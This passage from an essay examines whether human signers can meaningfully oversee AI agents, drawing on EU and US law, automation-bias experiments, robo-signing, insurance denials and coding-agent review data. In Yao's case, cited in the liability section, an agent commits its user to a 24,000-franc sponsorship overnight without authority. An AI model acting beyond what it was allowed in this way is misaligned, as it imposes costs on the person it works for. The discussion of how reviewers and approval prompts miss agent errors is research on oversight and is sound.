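None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies that follow the official technical standards can presume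 they comply, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The standard that covers human oversight was still in development.

Agents fit awkwardly into this scheme. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act does not define an agent and that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents by early 2026. On their reading, a recruitment agent that ranks candidates is high-risk, while a coding agent is generally subject to lighter duties. An agent that checks steel connections would probably also fall outside the high-risk rules.

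The Act also contains no method for judging oversight across a chain of agents. Suppose a recruiter's agent asks another company's agent to verify a candidate's degree, and the reply is wrong. Each company could show that a trained person supervised its own agent, but nobody supervised the exchange between them. Nannini and colleagues expect the new standards to deal only partly with such chains. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

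### Making someone pay

A legislature could also leave supervision to the companies and make them pay for the harm their agents do. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Someone harmed by an agent would then have a claim against a company that has the money to pay and can change the model.

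California's law AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability simply because the system acted autonomously, but it does not settle how a court should divide the blame between a developer and a user. The state also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

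Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. If the agent changed its goals without checking with the user, much of the responsibility would move to the developer under the rules for defective products. If the user and the agent planned the work together, courts would borrow from the law on independent contractors and professional negligence. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A court would ask whether he had authorised the agent to spend that much.

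For the steel frame, the log would record whether the engineer had told the agent what to do about missing loads, and whether the agent had reported its assumption and the engineer had clicked past the message. This record could give developers a reason to add more prompts, because every approval, even a careless one, would be evidence against the user. Yao's proposed standard for developers includes checking that the agent keeps to its constraints and being open about uncertainty. It would limit the added prompts only if courts also asked whether a person could realistically have read them.

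Logs are less useful when agents from several organisations work together. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe a "legal attribution gap", in which current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an architecture that registers each agent to at least one identified person or company. They consider it an open question whether deployers should face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they were not at fault. They warn that strict liability could deter firms from using agents if there is no way to manage and insure that exposure.

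### Tools that act without a doctor's signature

Some medical tools already work without a person signing off on each result. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and tells a clinic whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. No doctor has to interpret the photographs. In a trial of 900 patients, it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. If a clinic screened 1,000 people, 200 of whom had that level of disease, the tool would miss about 25 of them and refer about 84 others unnecessarily.

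The regulator knew these error rates when it authorised the tool and judged them acceptable for a screening test. This is close to what Green proposes, since the evidence and the public decision came before the tool was used. The clinic must still take usable photographs and follow up referrals, but nobody there claims to have checked each result.

Utah's prescription-renewal plan removes the doctor more gradually, after doctors have reviewed an initial batch of renewals. Politico reported that Doctronic, the company behind the AI, had obtained malpractice insurance for the AI. The task is narrow because a doctor has already chosen the medicine and the patient is already taking it.

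A regulator can assess such tools because each does one defined job, so its errors are easy to count. An agent that designs frames meets new problems in each job, so a trial on 900 earlier designs could not establish its error rate for the next unusual building. For routine work with fixed inputs and outputs, an institution could reasonably accept a measured error rate and stop requiring individual signatures, but where no such rate exists, somebody still has to judge each case.

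### What a named signer adds

Professional bodies can reply that liability usually takes effect after someone has been harmed, whereas a signer can stop the work beforehand. Suppose an unreviewed design has a one in 1,000 chance of a failure that would cost the firm $20 million, which makes the expected cost $20,000. If a proper review would cost $50,000 in wages and delay, a firm that considered only damages would skip it. But an engineer who seals the design without that review has already breached a duty, and the licensing board can act even if the structure never fails, as the court held in the Hyatt case.

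This check has limits. Boards often learn of a poor review only after something goes wrong, and a client whose engineer refuses may find another one, as the client in *Bird* did when an architect would not seal the plans. A refusal is most effective where the law requires a signature and every possible signer has the same duty. Much of the work that agents do has no such requirement, so a firm could, for example, replace a manager who refused to approve an agent's software.

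Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would also give the people who build AI the power to refuse. Sharma argues that companies pursue profit, that governments lack the expertise to control them alone, and that lawsuits against them have had little success. Sharma therefore proposes that AI engineers should need a licence to build commercial products and risk losing it for substandard work. As an example, Sharma cites the hundreds of AI tools that developers built for COVID-19 within months. Hospitals used some of them, although reviewers found none ready for patients. A licensed engineer might have refused to release them. But many people work on a large model, and an engineer who controlled only a small part of it could become a moral crumple zone too.

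Institutions also have to act through people. Someone must write the justification that Green asks for, read the logs that Passi and Singh want companies to keep, and decide what to do when reviewers miss a planted error. If everyone in the chain is responsible, each person may assume that someone else has done the check. That happened with the Hyatt walkways, where the engineer and the fabricator each left the connection to the other. Missouri disciplined the engineering firm as well as its two engineers.

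Sceptics and professional bodies agree on much of what a supervisor needs. NCEES's model rules require that the engineer have authority to change the work, and deployers in the EU must provide training and support as well as authority. Passi and Singh also want employers to provide dedicated time, which Baum and colleagues treat as non-negotiable. The two sides differ mainly over who is at fault when these are missing. In NSPE's Case 86-2, the ethics board faulted the chief engineer for sealing designs he had no time to review, but a sceptic would also ask who had given him so many designs.

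Both criticisms can be right. Suppose a firm gives an engineer 40 agent-made designs a week, and each needs three hours of review. In a 40-hour week the engineer can properly review 13 and should refuse to sign the other 27. The firm should be liable if it penalises the refusal or finds someone who will sign without looking. To enforce that, a court or licensing board would need to know how long a proper review takes, but neither the EU's Article 26 nor NCEES's model rules set a figure.

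## Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

All four views need somebody to examine an agent's work, but they differ on how many mistakes that person will catch. Professional rules assume that a competent person who looks properly will find most of them. Green and other sceptics think that people often won't. Organisations that use agents have mostly trusted reviewers to catch mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, cautions that people don't always review as effectively and consistently as such arrangements assume.

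### Why people miss a machine's errors

Automation bias produces errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning. An engineer might never open the calculation for a faulty connection because the agent's report lists no concerns about it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it. An engineer might accept the agent's finding that a connection passes even though the drawings on the desk show a heavier load than the agent used.

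In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people did a simulated flying task with either gauges alone or gauges and a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. People with the aid missed events that those with only the gauges noticed, and they followed the aid's wrong advice when the gauges contradicted it.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent about a reliable machine when other tasks compete for their attention. This complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. Many people intend to do other things while an agent works. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology firm use an agent that browses the web, and eight wanted to leave it running while they did something else. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe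 and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people, one of whom described checking an AI's work closely at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people monitoring for a rare signal are more likely to miss it the longer they watch and the rarer it is. An engineer who reads finished drawings at a comfortable pace can avoid long watches, but is still more likely to miss errors when they are rare.

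People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported it in 2005 using an artificial baggage-screening task. Their observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. Later work by Wolfe and Van Wert suggests this happens because, when targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one and give up searching sooner. Training doesn't remove the effect, which Wolfe and other colleagues also found in newly trained airport screeners.

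*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even though the experimenters had told them the proportion. The students were not pathologists, but they missed a smaller share of the cancerous cells when those cells were more common, so lack of skill does not explain the whole result.

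A more reliable agent can therefore be harder to check, although its work is still safer overall. At the error rates from the baggage experiment, if 500 of 1,000 designs were faulty, the reviewer would catch 465 and miss 35. If only ten were faulty, the reviewer would catch seven and miss three. Each fault is about four times as likely to be missed with the better agent, and the review contributes much less, so a client who trusts the seal is mostly trusting the agent. If the firm also used the better agent to produce 12 times as many designs, 36 faults would get through, about as many as before.

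### Professionals who receive faulty advice

In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, experience helped radiologists a good deal in resisting wrong advice, but even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the mammograms when the advice was wrong. The study gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

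Training in the weaknesses of AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

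Doctors given only sound suggestions averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, including three in which both groups received sound suggestions. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

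The suggestions were optional, and about 70% of doctors in each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those doctors was presumably larger than the average. But the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors with faulty advice did worse than they would have without AI.

The largest of these studies is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. About a third chose without AI recommendations. Another third had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and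 nationality. The rest had recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how often participants followed the advice, and they followed the two AIs equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the advice still affected their choices. Without AI, participants slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove their nationality bias.

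Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The effect for a signer is much the same, because reviewers who often override an AI will still catch few of its errors if the advice they reject is no worse than the advice they accept.

However, inattention may not be the reason. The experiment paid participants according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and the generic AI's predictions were about seven percentage points more accurate than the fair one's, so participants had some reason to accept the generic AI's advice. In interviews afterwards, some said they put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the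 study that individual oversight is not enough and that organisations need a system to correct both human and AI biases. This conclusion is close to the fourth view, though the experiment did not test such a system.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

People in these studies judged a single recommendation, but an agent delivers finished work that has often already passed automatic checks. To test what people do with such work, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 participants each write six short Python functions with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct for two of the functions, had an error that made the automatic checks fail for another two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks for the last two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. Halfway through, they saw how their first three solutions had done.

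Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| What the participant did | First round (36 defects) | Second round (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 33 | 32 |
| Aimed a check at the task's own requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 15 | 20 |
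| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but much of it was too general to help. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its own code, might not have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. Five times, participants produced evidence of a defect and failed to see what it meant.

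Participants' confidence gave almost no indication that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect survived, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed after participants saw their first results, falling from 4.17 to 4.09. They were somewhat better at judging how thoroughly they had checked, rating their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent almost twice as long on the tasks in which they caught it, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, although some of that time presumably went on repairs.

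Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results support the professional bodies' insistence that the signer be competent in the work itself.

Participants in the study also seemed to relax quickly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds, a single success may be enough to undo the caution that a failure produces, and a good agent succeeds often.

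Missing information causes similar trouble outside programming. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to use their web agent to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated one, much as the agent checking a steel frame assumed a typical load. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived out of state, which affects the price, and only two users noticed.

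### How experienced developers check agents

Developers who put an agent's code into a real product have more reason to check it than participants in an experiment, who have little to lose from a missed defect. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, most of whom used agents daily. The developers set limits on what the agent could do, planned the work with it, and reviewed its output afterwards, but rarely watched it work. Their oversight was therefore already more anticipatory than reactive, partly because they broke the work into tasks small enough to finish quickly.

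When they reviewed the results, many of them used shortcuts:

- They took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and reviewed the plan in place of the code.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when it used tools or methods they did not know.

Each shortcut misses a kind of error that agents make. An agent can depart from its plan, and silent defects pass the tests. The last shortcut is the hardest to reconcile with a professional's duties, because reviewers check least where they are least competent. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before. The developer had reviewed every line and said the lines "looked legit".

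Other reviewers use signs of quality that have little to do with correctness. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people mistook a fluent style or citations for accuracy. One of the 17 developers gave the same request to two agents and was reassured when they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to work that is too fast and too extensive to review in full. They also found that developers reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. Several let agents run freely on prototypes, but one who worked on a larger system read and approved every line because colleagues making decisions about the system would ask exactly how the code worked. That developer could probably answer the questions in Florida's test of responsible charge, while someone who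 had read only the plan and the test results might not be able to.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all 17 had volunteered. The interviews show that skilled people use these shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are or how many defects they let through.

### How far the experiments resemble real supervision

Reviewers probably did better in these experiments than they would at work. In the doctors' trial, half of the suggestions in the faulty group were wrong, and two thirds of the Python tasks contained an error. An agent in regular use should fail less often, so its supervisor would have less reason to expect a fault. The Python functions were also short, while a design that took an agent many hours has far more places where a reviewer could miss an error.

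Other features of these experiments make reviewers look worse than they would in practice. One participant in the programming study, who felt the tasks were unimportant, said they would check more in serious work. An engineer who could lose a licence has a strong motive to look harder, and usually knows the subject better than the students in the white blood cell experiment knew theirs. None of the experiments tested licensed engineers on designs they would have to seal.

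The systems were also older. The Joint Research Centre used simple statistical models from 2023, and Qazi and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o. Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, but their remaining errors aren't necessarily easier to find.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluations of clinical AI often fail to capture when the tool is useful to clinicians because they concentrate on measures such as trust and reliance. A doctor who accepts most of a good tool's advice may be using it sensibly. This criticism has less force for a signer, who vouches for each piece of work and cannot excuse a failure by pointing to a good average.

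### What raises detection

The programming study suggests that what reviewers check for matters more than how much they check. Participants fixed the silent defect in 26 of the 40 cases (65%) in which they tested something specific to the task, and in two of the other 31. Better programmers may have chosen better tests, so this difference doesn't show how much instructions alone would help. But a firm could require reviewers to write down what might be wrong with a design and how they tested for it, which would at least reveal when a review consisted only of general checks.

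Feedback may help too. The share of silent defects that participants fixed nearly doubled after they saw their earlier results. In the second round they aimed their checks better and interpreted the evidence better, though they did not check more often. Part of the gain may be practice, and one participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Most signers get much less feedback, because a defect in a building may take years to appear, or may never appear.

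A more direct remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people. Some participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, or had to wait for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that lets its staff choose their tools may end up without these protections.

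An engineer who designed the whole bridge before looking at the agent's version would lose the time the agent had saved. A partial judgment would take less time. Before opening the drawings, the engineer could write down the expected loads, a rough bending moment for the main beams and the safety features the site requires. In NSPE's case of the groundwater plans, such a list would have given Engineer A a good chance of noticing that features were missing. Buçinca and colleagues did not test partial judgments of this kind, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

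Reviewers need to see more than an agent's output. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output, and the agent did not fully succeed at any task. Different faults in a program can produce the same visible result, so the reviewers could not tell where a problem came from. Many agent developers have tried to help reviewers by showing them a trace of the agent's steps.

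Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a longer trace is not necessarily better. They tested three ways of summarising their web agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people judged whether finished answers were correct, and they identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides the process. However, the three formats came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

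The researchers then built the checklist into the full trace and compared it with the agent's original display, using 12 new people and answers from GPT-5. Reviewers judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

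The ticks on the checklist may be one reason, because the researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account. A requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. A signer who works from a checklist should therefore fill in the results personally, or have software fill them in from a source other than the agent's report.

Another approach is to send reviewers only the doubtful parts of the work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with members of the public, using questions where the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. In one version, people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. They gained 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but their 5.3-point gain on questions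 it got wrong was not statistically significant.

In the other version, the model split each question into smaller ones, and people answered those on which its confidence was below 80%. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts. It did not improve accuracy at detecting deception, presumably because the signs of deception lay in the conversation as a whole. Many design faults likewise lie in how the parts fit together.

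The approach also depends on the machine's ability to identify its doubtful answers, and GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems that differed in this ability, although their accuracy without review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, so an employer can't tell from an agent's accuracy alone how much of its work will need review.

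Adding reviewers may not help if they decide by majority vote. Epping and colleagues found that a majority vote of seven students missed even more of the rare cancerous cells than a typical student did. This can happen when each reviewer misses more than half the defects. If three reviewers each independently miss 60%, their majority vote will miss 65%. If any single objection triggered a closer look instead, only the 22% that all three missed would escape it. Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, so the benefit would be smaller, and the rule would also produce more false alarms.

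One remedy for the low-prevalence effect is to make errors less rare. Airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards. Epping and colleagues ran a related field experiment on an app where people label medical images for prizes. One in five of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell, and the researchers varied the proportion in a separate set of images on which people received feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images when half of the feedback images showed them than when one in five did. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. Catching more cancerous cells came with some additional false alarms.

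A firm could do the same with an agent's designs, but this would add a lot of work where real defects are rare. If one design in 100 is faulty, the firm would have to add about 25 designs with planted faults for every 100 real ones to make one in five faulty, giving the reviewer a quarter more work. The planted faults would also have to be as subtle as the agent's own, and someone would have to make sure that none of the planted designs reached a fabricator.

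## What happens when the work outruns the signer's time

Every method of catching more errors takes a reviewer's time, and some signers have had only seconds for each item. Under professional rules, the signer is still to blame, but on the fourth view, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the workload. Well-documented failures in mortgage lending, health insurance and law help to separate the two explanations because the signers were under very different pressure in each.

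### Foreclosure affidavits at 400 a day

In many US states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. The lender usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who claims to know the loan records. The judge often decides without hearing that person testify. After the housing crash, mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments for lenders, needed an enormous number of these affidavits.

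Jeffrey Stephan signed affidavits for the loan servicer GMAC. In Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he testified that he received about 400 documents a day, or 6,000 to 8,000 a month. If he did nothing else in an eight-hour day, he had about 72 seconds for each. Outside lawyers supplied the figures, and his team of 14 printed the documents, stamped his name on them and brought them to him in folders. He had three days of training for the job. The affidavit in the Maine case stated that he had custody and control of the loan records, but he did not know how payments were entered into the company's computer system or how anyone checked their accuracy. He kept no log of what he signed and could not remember signing that affidavit.

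Stephan said that he compared affidavits with the computer system before signing, but ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* summarises his testimony as an admission that neither he nor his team verified the information. Even by his own account, he was comparing the affidavits with figures whose accuracy he could not vouch for. Signers at other companies did no better. Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document and relied on a contractor to check the contents. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase relied on her staff, saying she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

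In 2011, four federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve, published a review of 14 mortgage servicers that together handled more than two thirds of the market. Each servicer was starting or completing between 100 and more than 25,000 foreclosures a month. The examiners found that most had too few staff and had trained them poorly, and that managers stressed output and deadlines and did not monitor workloads properly. At most servicers, nobody could clearly trace the figures in an affidavit back to the company's records, and the few internal audits had missed the underlying problems. The servicers saved money by working this way, but the signers gained little beyond keeping their jobs.

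The practice became a national scandal because lawyers for borrowers questioned the signers under oath. After Stephan's testimony, GMAC's parent company halted evictions in 23 states, according to the ABA Journal's *Ally Employee’s Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. Bank of America announced that it had found no problems but would resubmit 102,000 affidavits, according to the federal housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG (2012)). The agencies took enforcement action against all 14 servicers, and in 2012 the largest ones agreed to a settlement worth up to $25 billion.

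Most of the foreclosures may still have been justified. In about 2,800 files, examiners found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and that the servicers generally had the right to foreclose. Where the amounts owed were wrong, the error was typically under $500, and it hurt the borrower in nearly half of the cases. But a small number of foreclosures should have stopped because the borrower was protected by military service, had just filed for bankruptcy or had agreed to a trial change to the loan. To catch these cases, someone had to look specifically for reasons to stop, since the borrowers really were behind and checking the debt more carefully would not have exposed the problem.

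Peter Ticktin, a lawyer who represented 3,000 homeowners and collected 150 depositions, blamed the employers, who he said "hired people who would never question authority" (Star-Advertiser, *‘Robo-signers’ were no experts*). He was hardly neutral, but GMAC's later conduct supports him. ProPublica reported in 2011 that the company was still relying on documents Stephan had signed. It also reported, citing a former employee and a consumer lawyer, that he still worked there.

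### Insurance claims denied in batches

Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had even less time per item. In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum on PxDx, a program that compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures Cigna would pay for. When they did not match, a Cigna doctor signed a denial, usually without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50.

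At that average, doctors spent 100 hours in all on the 300,000 denials. Ten minutes on each file would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 145 doctors working full time for the two months, so Cigna had evidently not planned for anyone to read the files.

Cigna gained from both the saved time and the denials. It estimated in its own documents that adding one more test to the program would save about $2.4 million a year and that about 5% of patients would appeal. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the program sped up payment for low-cost tests and, because the review came after treatment, never denied anyone care.

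The practice became public because reporters obtained internal records and former employees talked. Patients sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment. Neither state sets a minimum time for the review, and neither do the state laws on doctors' use of AI.

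### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for precedents and received six cases that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca had not read any of the cases it cited. No employer's quota explains what happened. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

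Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as the lawyer can tell after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". LoDuca made that statement about research he had not looked at. He could easily have made it true, since looking up six cases in a legal database takes minutes. He trusted the person who had done the work, as an engineer does when stamping someone else's plans.

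The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, which passed 500 entries in November 2025. Many of the cases involve people representing themselves, but lawyers keep appearing in it despite heavier penalties. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, including two who had not used a chatbot but had put their names to the filings. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment had not deterred others. Two months later, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were invented.

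These errors usually come to light within weeks because the opposing lawyers look up the cases. Few patients could check a denial that way, and few borrowers could check an affidavit. The penalties also fall on the person who signed. Rubber-stamping is still not rare in court filings, so overwork and impunity can't be its only causes.

### Approving an agent's next action

Users of AI agents make smaller decisions many more times a day. A coding agent may ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for a whole job.

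Anthropic thinks most of the commands users are asked to approve are routine and safe, so a 97% approval rate does not show that users are careless. To see how people respond to an unsafe command, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a program that judged each command automatically, blocked 89% of the same commands.

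Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier, which also makes its product more convenient. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers on real systems may do better. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the fastest clickers from the start. Even so, a developer would have to be several times as careful as these testers to catch most dangerous commands.

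People also let agents run without approvals more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

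The same study found less human involvement in more complex tasks. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human oversight covered 87% of actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% in complex ones. A hospital that grades supervision by risk does the reverse, supervising riskier work more closely. Complex tasks involve more steps, so approving each step is more tiresome, and users may have put other safeguards in place. But if they simply stopped approving steps, they did so in the tasks where errors were hardest to spot.

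### When a company doubles its output of code

Permission prompts cover single actions. The finished code usually goes into a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered them, in June 2025, to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average developer was producing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

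Because more developers were also contributing, total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
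| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviews with written comments accounted for almost all of the decline in human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting, but nobody could tell from the record whether that had happened.

Percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. About 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310, so the number of pull requests without human review rose about ninefold.

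The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Many of the lost reviews may also have been catching few problems, or the automated reviewers may have been catching the same problems.

But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and a defect can go unnoticed for longer than the study lasted. He and his colleagues caution that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Review also teaches a second person how the code works, and a stable rate of reversals cannot show whether anyone learned it. The company was an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, so the results may not apply to a company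 with older software.

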